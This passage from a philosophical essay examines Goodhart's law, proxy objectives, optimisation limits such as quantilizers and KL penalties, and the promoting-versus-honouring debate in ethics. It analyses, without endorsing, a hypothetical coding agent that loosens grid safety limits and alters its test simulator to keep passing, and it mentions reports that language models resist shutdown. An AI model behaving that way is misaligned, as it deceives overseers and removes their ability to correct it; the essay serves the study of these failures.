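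When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because all three explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. Each needs only a description of the behaviour and a short extra instruction. A more believable account might be that the person loves music but buys tickets too late and overestimates how much they will enjoy the support act. This is more complicated because it must describe both the preferences and the mistakes. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they can't get from behaviour alone.

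The result doesn't show that people have no preferences. People usually understand one another well enough, because they share many assumptions about what humans want and what mistakes they make. But if designers have to build such assumptions into a machine, the ones they choose partly determine the V that the machine infers.

### Goodhart's law without a V

The AI alignment researcher Charlie Steiner argues that humans have no true utility function V inside them to discover. To derive values from a person, an observer has to decide what counts as part of the person, which circumstances to consider, what to do when the person contradicts themselves, and how to extend their preferences to new situations. There is no uniquely correct way to make these choices, and different reasonable choices give different values.

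Suppose somebody watches television most evenings but says they want to practise the piano. One model of their values relies on what they do, and another on what they say. The scores in this example are invented.

| Plan | Score based on what they do | Score based on what they say |
|---|---|---|
| The usual mix of evenings | 6 | 6 |
| A slightly better mix | 7 | 7 |
| Television every evening | 9 | 2 |
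| Piano every evening | 2 | 9 |

Neither model is obviously wrong. Some people watch television out of weakness, and others talk about the piano only because it sounds impressive.

Steiner asks what Goodhart's law can then mean, since it normally describes a gap between U and V. He wants a "relative" version that doesn't compare an AI system's values with one fixed set of human values. The table suggests how this might work. The two models agree about ordinary plans, but maximising either one leads to a plan that the other rates very poorly. So optimisation can lead to plans on which reasonable models of a person disagree sharply, even if none of the models is the true one. Some plans are also bad on every reasonable model. We don't need an exact V to say that the planner has failed if it plays a recording of a dinner party to a phone in an empty room.

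One of Steiner's readers objected that his reasons show that a person's values are hard to infer, not that there are none to infer. The reader also defended the usual practice of assuming V, because Goodhart's law serves as an impossibility argument, which is stronger when its assumptions favour the other side as much as possible. If maximising a proxy goes wrong even when a definite V exists, doubts about V can't remove the problem.

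This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that denying that V exists removes the danger. However, some arguments depend on stronger assumptions about V than others. Cross and colleagues' theorem, in which U gives only one outcome in a million the wrong score, requires V to have an exact score for every outcome. If people's values are indefinite, there may be no fact about whether such a small difference is an error. Neth's condition of Actual Balance doesn't require exact scores. Indefinite values therefore weaken the claim that tiny errors are disastrous, but not the claim that it is harmful to ignore something people clearly care about.

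### Values as influences on decisions

The AI researcher Alex Turner thinks it is a mistake to treat values as quantities to maximise. On his account, a value is something that influences a person's decisions in certain situations. Someone who values sweets has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for a sweet when they see one, or planning a trip to the shop when they are hungry. If they lost a few of these, they would still value sweets. None of these tendencies is a score for whole futures, so Turner regards "maximise this value" as a type error, meaning an operation applied to the wrong kind of thing.

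On this view, values don't have to be exact to produce good results. If one student cares a little more about grades and another a little more about learning, both will probably study hard and do well. Turner also imagines two children, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about their mother's opinion of how hard they work. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her. The first, if they think about their own thinking, will try not to fool themselves, because self-deception wouldn't get the work done.

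This would explain why people with roughly defined values usually don't ruin their lives by pursuing them. Turner denies only that a system's values must be perfect. He still expects a very powerful system that cares mainly about something irrelevant, such as paperclips, to kill everyone.

An agent with values of this kind still has to choose between plans. In Turner's rough sketch of an agent that values diamonds, the agent considers five changes to its plan at a time and adopts one if it expects the change to lead to more diamonds. This is still a search for a higher score. It is safer than searching every possible plan because the agent considers few options and doesn't want to find plans that fool it. But a more capable agent would presumably consider more plans, and Turner admits that he has no satisfactory design yet.

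Turner's definition may also be too broad. He describes a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. The impulse to abuse her influences the man's decisions, so by the definition it is one of his values. Turner calls it an unendorsed value and expects the man to stay away from the house. This is sensible, but the account now depends heavily on endorsement. A smoker's craving may influence far more decisions than their wish to quit, so counting the decisions each one influences won't show which to serve.

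### Value capture

A fixed measure can also change what people care about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases in which people start with rich and subtle values, encounter a simplified version, usually a number, and let it take over their reasoning. For example, somebody might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the steps. Nguyen's objection is roughly this:

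1. People rarely know in advance exactly what they care about.
2. They find out by acting on a rough idea, noticing how their life goes, and revising the idea.
3. An institution's measure has to mean the same thing for everyone, so individuals can't revise it to suit themselves.
4. Someone who adopts such a measure as their own value therefore stops refining what they care about.

A walker who wants to be healthier may notice that climbing hills with a friend makes them happier than walking round a car park, and decide that company and scenery are part of what they wanted. A step counter measures neither, and a slow climb may produce fewer steps per hour, so a walker who cares only about the count has a reason to choose the car park.

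Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but finds it unclear what. A simple measure always leaves something out, but it can help people act when the full value is too complicated to measure. A step counter, for example, may help somebody start walking. Nguyen's argument is most convincing when the measure replaces the value. It doesn't count against using a step counter for a month and then stopping.

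Value capture is hard to detect because it can close the gap between U and V. The walker who now cares only about steps is getting what they value, and would say so in a survey. We can call this a loss only by appealing to what they used to value, or to what they would have come to value if they had kept revising their values. If people's values are indefinite, there may be no single answer to what they would have come to value.

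The same thing could happen if a machine settles people's hard choices for them. Cherwell compares this to letting parents decide, which turns people into whoever their parents want them to be. Suppose the person with free evenings had found concerts and dinners on a par, and the planner chose concerts every time because it had to rank one higher. After a few years the person might know a lot about music and have few friends left to invite to dinner. They would then prefer concerts, which would make the planner's scores correct.

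## What follows for objectives that score only outcomes

A maximising planner needs a utility function. Neth's dilemma is that people can't write down a function broad enough to capture what they value, and any function narrow enough to write down is only a proxy. Under plausible conditions, maximising a fixed proxy eventually makes things worse.

Neth compares this with a dispute about inductive reasoning in the 1940s. Rudolf Carnap had built a formal logic for learning from evidence, and Nelson Goodman objected that its results depend on the choice of basic predicates. Carnap agreed, and suggested that a separate theory was needed to choose them. Decision theory has a similar gap, because it explains what to do with a utility function but not which one to use. Neth concludes that consequentialist decision procedures are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to cost-benefit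 analysis and to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

The word "eventually" matters a lot here because some decisions are made only once. A council that uses cost-benefit analysis to choose between three routes for a bypass may pick the wrong one, but it doesn't keep maximising the same measure until everything the measure omits has reached its minimum. Neth accepts that a proxy can improve things for a while. He expects more trouble from AI systems, partly because one system may operate across the whole planet, where a bad proxy can do far more harm than one person could.

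### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how complicated a safe objective would have to be, which the dilemma leaves open. It illustrates the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's objective, U, depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The agent scores very well on U, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

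A designer who had foreseen these two tricks could have ruled them out, but there are too many possible tricks to list. The danger comes from the agent's competence. An agent that did nothing would have left the grid as it was, and one that acted at random would almost certainly have done the same, since people would rarely accept its changes to the code.

In the model, the designer writes U first. The agent then learns exactly how the world works and behaves in whatever way gives the highest expected U. Both U and V score only the outcome, and V lies between −1 and 1. If the agent's expected V is to reach a safety threshold t, then, under assumptions that come up below,

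information about V in U ≥ (1/a) × D(t, b)

- The left side is the mutual information between U and V, measured in bits. A designer who conveys V in a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question supplies at most one.
- The threshold t lies somewhere between b and the starting value. The starting value is the best expected V an agent can get from behaviour chosen without any information about the world or V. A robot with an untrained network, for instance, falls over and lies there, and the world stays about as good as it was.
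- The baseline b describes an agent that knows the world perfectly but maximises an objective unrelated to V. It is the best average V such an agent can achieve, plus half the standard deviation of V in that case. Marklund and colleagues expect b to be close to zero, because a very capable agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective.
- The attainability a measures how reliably a fully informed agent could bring about one particular outcome. For each outcome, one takes the highest probability the agent could achieve and averages it over the ways the world might be. The largest of these averages is a.
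- D(t, b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability b. It equals t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001, D is 4.48 − 0.50, or about 4 bits. U must then contain about 4 million bits of information about V if the attainability is one in a million, and about 4 trillion bits if it is one in 10¹².

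A simple case shows why the two factors multiply. There are a million drawers, each holding a huge number of outcomes. One outcome in a thousand is good (V = 1), and the rest are worthless (V = 0). One drawer will be unlocked at random, and the designer has to write U without knowing which. The agent then takes the outcome with the highest U in that drawer.

For the agent to find a good outcome half the time, U has to identify a good outcome in about half the drawers. Identifying one takes about 10 bits, because only one in a thousand is good, so half a million drawers take 5 million bits. Any half of the drawers will do, which reduces the total by about a million, to 4 million bits. The designer can't reduce it further, because information about one drawer doesn't help with another. In this special case, the average alone, 0.001, can serve as b. The general theorem adds half the standard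 deviation to the average, which gives a weaker minimum of about 2 million bits.

### How much depends on the inputs

| Threshold t | Baseline b | Attainability a | Minimum bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 4 million |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 10¹² | 4 trillion |
| 0.5 | 0.000001 | 1 in a million | 9 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in a million | 740,000 |
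| 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 in a million | 20,000 |

The result depends most on the attainability of outcomes, which is the input people know least about. Nobody knows how to measure it in the real world. Making it a thousand times smaller multiplies the requirement by a thousand, while making the baseline a thousand times smaller only roughly doubles the requirement.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, about as much as the plain text of a novel. A designer who relied on pairwise comparisons would need at least 4 million of them to collect that much, which is a lot but not impossible. Collecting four trillion bits would take 500 yes-or-no answers from every person alive.

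Marklund and colleagues think the true requirement is far higher. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case the first ones are unattainable. But D measures the information needed to point to some safe outcome, which is much less than the information needed to describe that outcome in full, unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. They might be that rare among all possible strings of data, since almost all such strings are noise. But then the words "not noise" would exclude nearly all the unsafe strings, and the theorem assumes that no such short description exists.

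This assumption treats V as independent across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, even one that differs only in the colour of a concert seat. Nobody could learn such values from examples, and human values are not independent in this way.

A second theorem relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into cells. V is the same for all outcomes within a cell and independent between cells, so one example reveals V for the whole cell. The formula stays the same, but the variable a now measures how reliably an agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell, which may be much easier than reaching a particular outcome. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is about 63%, so the minimum drops from 4 million bits to about 6.

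Marklund and colleagues avoid this drop by considering a world without chance in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the requirement stays in the millions. They acknowledge that the real world won't fit this pattern exactly. Engineers can usually keep a grid running in many different ways, and if a broken cable rules out some, others remain. The formula therefore matters less than how far V generalises and how often similar outcomes become unattainable together.

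The theorem also requires that U not depend on what the agent did. If outcomes included a full record of the agent's actions, the designer could give the highest score to every outcome in which the agent had done nothing. Writing this U takes no information about V, and the agent would stay at or near the starting value, which is safe in the model's terms. That would contradict the theorem, so its assumptions can't all hold for such outcomes. In the grid example, outcomes include logs of how the code was tested and used, which record much of what the agent did, so it is doubtful that the theorem applies to that example.

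Marklund and colleagues write in their abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. Their assumptions make this claim too strong. They also acknowledge that developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, so the system isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. The designer in the model also has to finish U before the agent learns about the world. Marklund and colleagues hope that an agent that keeps asking about outcomes it is unsure of and receiving feedback would need much less information in advance.

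### Holding the agent back

If strong optimisation causes the trouble, weaker optimisation might avoid it. Marklund and colleagues prove such a result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent chooses only among the behaviours that look best to somebody who knows nothing about the world or V. It picks each with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the behaviour's expected score and λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 all are equally likely, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to a maximiser. If these behaviours sometimes differ in V, some U and some λ above zero together beat the starting value, however few bits the designer can convey.

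Suppose there are 1,000 behaviours. U and V are both 0.6 for 500 of them and both 0.4 for another 499. The last is a disaster, with a V of −1 but a U of 2.

| Pressure λ | Chance of the disaster | Expected V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.503 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 0.490 |
| 5 | 62% | −0.41 |
| 10 | 99.95% | −1.00 |

The best setting gains about 0.005, while too much pressure loses almost 1.5. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists, but the gain may be small, and the theorem doesn't specify where the designer should stop. Its proof also uses a convenient proxy, a small multiple of V plus noise unrelated to V. Optimising a proxy with systematic errors might lower V from the start.

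Developers of language models use a similar method when they penalise a model for moving far from a base model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines what happens when the base only imitates somebody trustworthy. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain harmful action. An imitator trained on limited data can't rule the action out and might assign it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Measured by KL divergence, the person differs from the imitator by only about 0.001 bits. But an agent that always takes the harmful action differs from the imitator by only about 10 bits, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, even though the agent's divergence from the trusted person is infinite. More data helps only a little, because the divergence that developers can safely allow grows extremely slowly.

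Kwa and colleagues showed that heavy-tailed errors in U can defeat such a penalty too. They point out that an upper limit on the reward for each answer prevents this failure. Limiting only the average reward doesn't help. Once the average is near its limit, the agent can gain more by moving back towards the base model, and V then falls to the base model's level.

Neth's suggestion to stop when things get worse needs no base model. He considers it plausible for public policy, although laws or institutions may require officials to keep pursuing a failing target. With an AI system, the system must also let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks building a system that accepts shutdown is probably easier than finding the best proxy for every situation.

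### Quantilizers

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits optimisation and comes with a guarantee. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it approaches a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

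*New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, states the guarantee that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Suppose an action drawn from that distribution has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster, and q is 0.01. In the worst case, all the disastrous actions are in the top 1% and make up 0.00001/0.01 of it, so the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. It can't rise further, because the quantilizer never makes any action more than 100 times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The guarantee holds whatever U is, even if somebody designed U to make the disastrous actions score highly.

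*Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody can vouch for any particular one. A maximiser with a faulty measure of quality might pick out the rotten one.

Choosing q means weighing a better score against a larger possible loss. Suppose the actions' U scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and actions drawn from the trusted distribution cause an average loss of 0.05 that U omits.

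| Fraction q | Average U | Largest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

In this example, choosing from the top tenth gives the best guarantee. Narrowing the choice to the top hundredth adds only 0.45 to U and could add another 4.5 in hidden harm. But to work this out, the designer needs some idea of the average hidden harm, which U by definition leaves out. The calculation also assumes that U never omits a benefit. If people's ordinary actions sometimes do a lot of good that U doesn't count, a quantilizer may lose that good, and the guarantee doesn't cover the loss.

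A quantilizer protects against rare disasters much better than against a fault that most high-scoring actions share. The planner with six free evenings has 729 possible plans. If it gives them equal weight and picks at random from the top 1%, it chooses among seven: six concerts, or five concerts and one dinner in any order. V, the total that discounts repeats, averages 30.8 over these seven plans and 37.0 over all 729. The quantilizer therefore does better on average than the maximiser, whose six concerts have a V of 24.5, but worse than choosing at random from all the plans.

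The planner could instead start from the plans this person has made, which probably never included five concerts in a week. This would work better, but it depends on the person's past habits being good. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions should come from. A distribution that is safe in familiar circumstances may not be safe in new ones, where people would have behaved differently if they had known more.

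MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each of which a person takes once in 1,000 occasions. Ordinary behaviour then leads to disaster one time in a billion. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses each step separately can raise the chance of each step to 1 in 10, and the chance of disaster to 1 in 1,000. The risk has grown by a factor of a million, instead of 100 for a single step, and the factor increases with every further step. The designer could apply the limit once to the whole sequence of actions, but would then need a trusted distribution over sequences.

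Another worry is that an agent that settles for a "good enough" result might build a maximiser to do the work, since that is an effective way to get such a result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. How unlikely it is depends on whose behaviour the distribution describes. AI engineers build optimisers for a living, so a quantilizer based on an AI engineer's behaviour might well build one too.

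A quantilizer's main drawback is that it limits invention. Marklund and colleagues note that outcome-based objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. If a researcher would propose the right treatment only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects it at most once in 10 million. The limit that keeps strange disasters unlikely also applies to strange successes. Cross and colleagues nevertheless think their results support using designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, over relying on training alone. This is reasonable for tasks that people already do fairly well, where a modest improvement is worth having.

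### A standard of rightness and a way of deciding

A consequentialist can accept all these problems and deny that they count against consequentialism. In 1971 the philosopher R. Eugene Bales (not the Bales of the argument about AI and expected utility) distinguished two things that a theory like utilitarianism might provide: an account of what makes actions right and a procedure for deciding what to do. "The best investment is the one that will earn the most" is a correct standard for judging investments, but it doesn't help anyone choose shares. If consequentialism is only a standard, the difficulty of writing V down makes the theory hard to apply but doesn't show that it is false.

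Peter Railton developed this idea in his 1984 paper *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He describes Juan, who lives apart from his wife Linda and spends money on an extra trip to see her when she is low. The money could do more good if he gave it to charity. Juan loves her, so he goes without comparing the two. But he thinks the world is better when people have relationships like theirs, and he would reconsider how he lives if he came to believe otherwise. Railton calls such a person a sophisticated consequentialist. Railton accepts that a particular trip may be wrong by the consequentialist standard, even if it comes from the character that does the most good overall.

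On this view, Neth's conclusion is advice that a consequentialist should take. Derek Parfit made a similar point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If trying to produce the best outcomes leads to worse ones, then a theory whose aim is the best outcomes implies that people shouldn't try, at least not directly, so the theory hasn't failed in its own terms.

Juan still has to judge whether his way of life is going well. Comparing procedures by their results requires some estimate of V, so the proxy problem recurs in the choice between procedures. It is usually milder there, because Juan chooses among a few ways of living and watches each for years, whereas the planner compares 729 plans by one number in a moment. A rough sense of better and worse is enough for Juan, and with so few options, errors in his judgment are unlikely to determine which one he chooses.

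This protection disappears if something searches a vast number of procedures, as neural network training does. Training adjusts the settings that determine how the system behaves and keeps the changes that raise a score. The finished system, like Juan, may never calculate an outcome's value, but the selection that produced it was as direct as the planner's. Choosing procedures instead of actions therefore helps only as long as the search stays small.

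The distinction also doesn't make the engineer's task easier. A person can hold a standard of rightness and decide by other means, such as habit, affection or advice, but a machine that runs on expected utility maximisation needs a function it can compute. Even a correct standard can't serve as that function if nobody can write it down.

### Promoting a value and honouring it

Some philosophers reject the standard as well. In a 1991 essay, Philip Pettit, who defends consequentialism, describes the disagreement as one about how to respond to a value. Promoting a value means bringing about as much of it as possible, while honouring it means acting in accordance with it oneself, even if this leads to less of it overall. Consequentialists hold that people should promote every value, and their opponents hold that people should honour at least some.

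If Ann could get two colleagues to keep their promises by breaking one of her own, promoting the value of promise-keeping would mean breaking her promise, while honouring that value would mean keeping it. Promoting the value also requires more information, because Ann has to predict what other people will do and count the promises they keep. To honour it, she only has to know what she has promised.

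An agent can therefore honour a value without measuring how much of it the world contains, which leaves a maximiser no such measure to inflate. Marklund and colleagues make a related distinction between consequentialist objectives and "deontological" ones, which evaluate the agent's actions directly. Their example is training a system to imitate people. This training also maximises a score, but the score is highest when the system does what people do, and people already know roughly what that leads to. The drawback, which a quantilizer shares in part, is that an imitator won't discover how to do things nobody knows how to do.

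Proxy problems return if a system honours one value while maximising something else. Suppose a sales program must never say anything false but otherwise maximises sales. It will look for true statements that mislead, such as "nine in ten customers came back", when most of them came back for a refund. The rule against false statements is a proxy for honesty, and maximising sales pushes the program towards statements that satisfy the rule but are dishonest. A person who honours honesty for its own sake doesn't search for such statements. So the protection comes partly from the rule and partly from the absence of a strong search for ways around it.

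### Rewriting rules as outcomes

The distinction between promoting a value and honouring it may seem artificial, because one can consequentialise a rule against lying by giving a low score to any outcome in which the agent lies. If every moral theory could be recast this way, every theory would be a kind of consequentialism, and an objection to scoring outcomes would apply to all of them.

Campbell Brown argues in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some theories can't take this form, at least if consequentialism means maximising the good. He breaks consequentialism into three conditions and, for each condition, describes theories that violate it. The conditions are his, and the examples here are simple illustrations.

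Agent neutrality requires one ranking of outcomes for everybody. Suppose nobody may break a promise, even to stop somebody else from breaking one. Ann must then keep her promise even if Bob will break his as a result, so the ranking has to put "Bob breaks his promise" above "Ann breaks hers". The same rule applies to Bob, so the ranking also has to reverse that order, and no single ranking can do both.

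The second condition rules out moral dilemmas. On some theories, a person who has made two promises and can keep only one does wrong whatever they do. But a ranking of a few options always has at least one at the top, so at least one option is always permissible.

The third condition, which Brown calls dominance, roughly requires the verdict on two actions to stay consistent when other options are added or removed. A guest who thinks it rude to take the largest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one, but will take the medium slice if there is also a large one. A ranking of slices would have to put small above medium in the first case and medium above small in the second.

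Defenders of consequentialising can reply to each kind of case, either by giving every agent a separate ranking or by rewriting "taking the medium slice" as "taking the largest slice on offer". Brown shows that these moves change what consequentialism is, so a defender who makes them can't claim to have kept the original theory. Neth sets this dispute aside because he isn't defending consequentialism as an ethical theory.

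A machine needs only its own ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't matter if other agents need different ones. But having its own ranking isn't enough to reproduce a rule against lying. Suppose U deducts 100 for every lie the planner ever tells. If one lie today would spare it from telling two tomorrow, the planner lies today. Someone who follows the rule would refuse, and would deal with tomorrow's temptation when it came. To match that refusal, U has to score a lie told now as worse than any number of the planner's own later lies. U then changes from day to day, and the planner may have reason to stop its later self from acting on a different ranking.

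If the designer gets every verdict right, a perfect maximiser of the rewritten function behaves exactly like somebody who follows the rule, so consequentialising is harmless in itself. It becomes dangerous when the designer makes errors, because a mistake in a function over all outcomes can give an enormous score to some outcome nobody considered, and the maximiser will look for it. A mistake in a rule against lying usually permits some lies or forbids some true statements, which can be serious, but the rule alone gives no reason to pursue anything extreme.

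### How far the argument reaches

The proxy argument is strongest against a system that scores outcomes with a fixed, incomplete function and searches hard for the highest score, especially where the function omits something that competes for resources or the search goes far beyond familiar outcomes. Consequentialists who use estimates to choose between a few familiar policies, and who revise the estimates when the results disappoint, face the ordinary risk of being wrong. Most cost-benefit analysis is like this. A charity evaluator that directs large sums by one measure of cost-effectiveness is closer to the dangerous case, especially if charities learn to raise their scores instead of improving their work.

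Proxy failures don't refute consequentialism as a standard of rightness, because every claim that optimising a proxy goes wrong relies on a judgement that the resulting outcomes are bad. A consequentialist can use the theorems as evidence about which procedures lead to bad outcomes. Someone who doubts that V exists has a separate reason to reject the standard, and proxy failures don't settle whether V exists.

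A theory rewritten to include every rule and relationship people care about can't be accused of leaving things out, but it faces the other side of Neth's dilemma, because nobody can write out the whole function. Some of the rules are easy to write on their own, though. "Don't alter the simulator" is short, and a designer can enforce it without knowing the value of any outcome, for instance by denying the coding agent access to the simulator. Marklund and colleagues' theorem is not an objection to this kind of limit, which restricts what the agent can do instead of scoring the results.

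Rules can still turn into proxies when institutions have to check whether people follow them. To respect patients' right to decide about their own treatment, a hospital may ask for a signed consent form before every operation. If managers judge staff by whether the forms are complete, staff have a reason to collect signatures quickly and less reason to make sure patients understand what they are signing.
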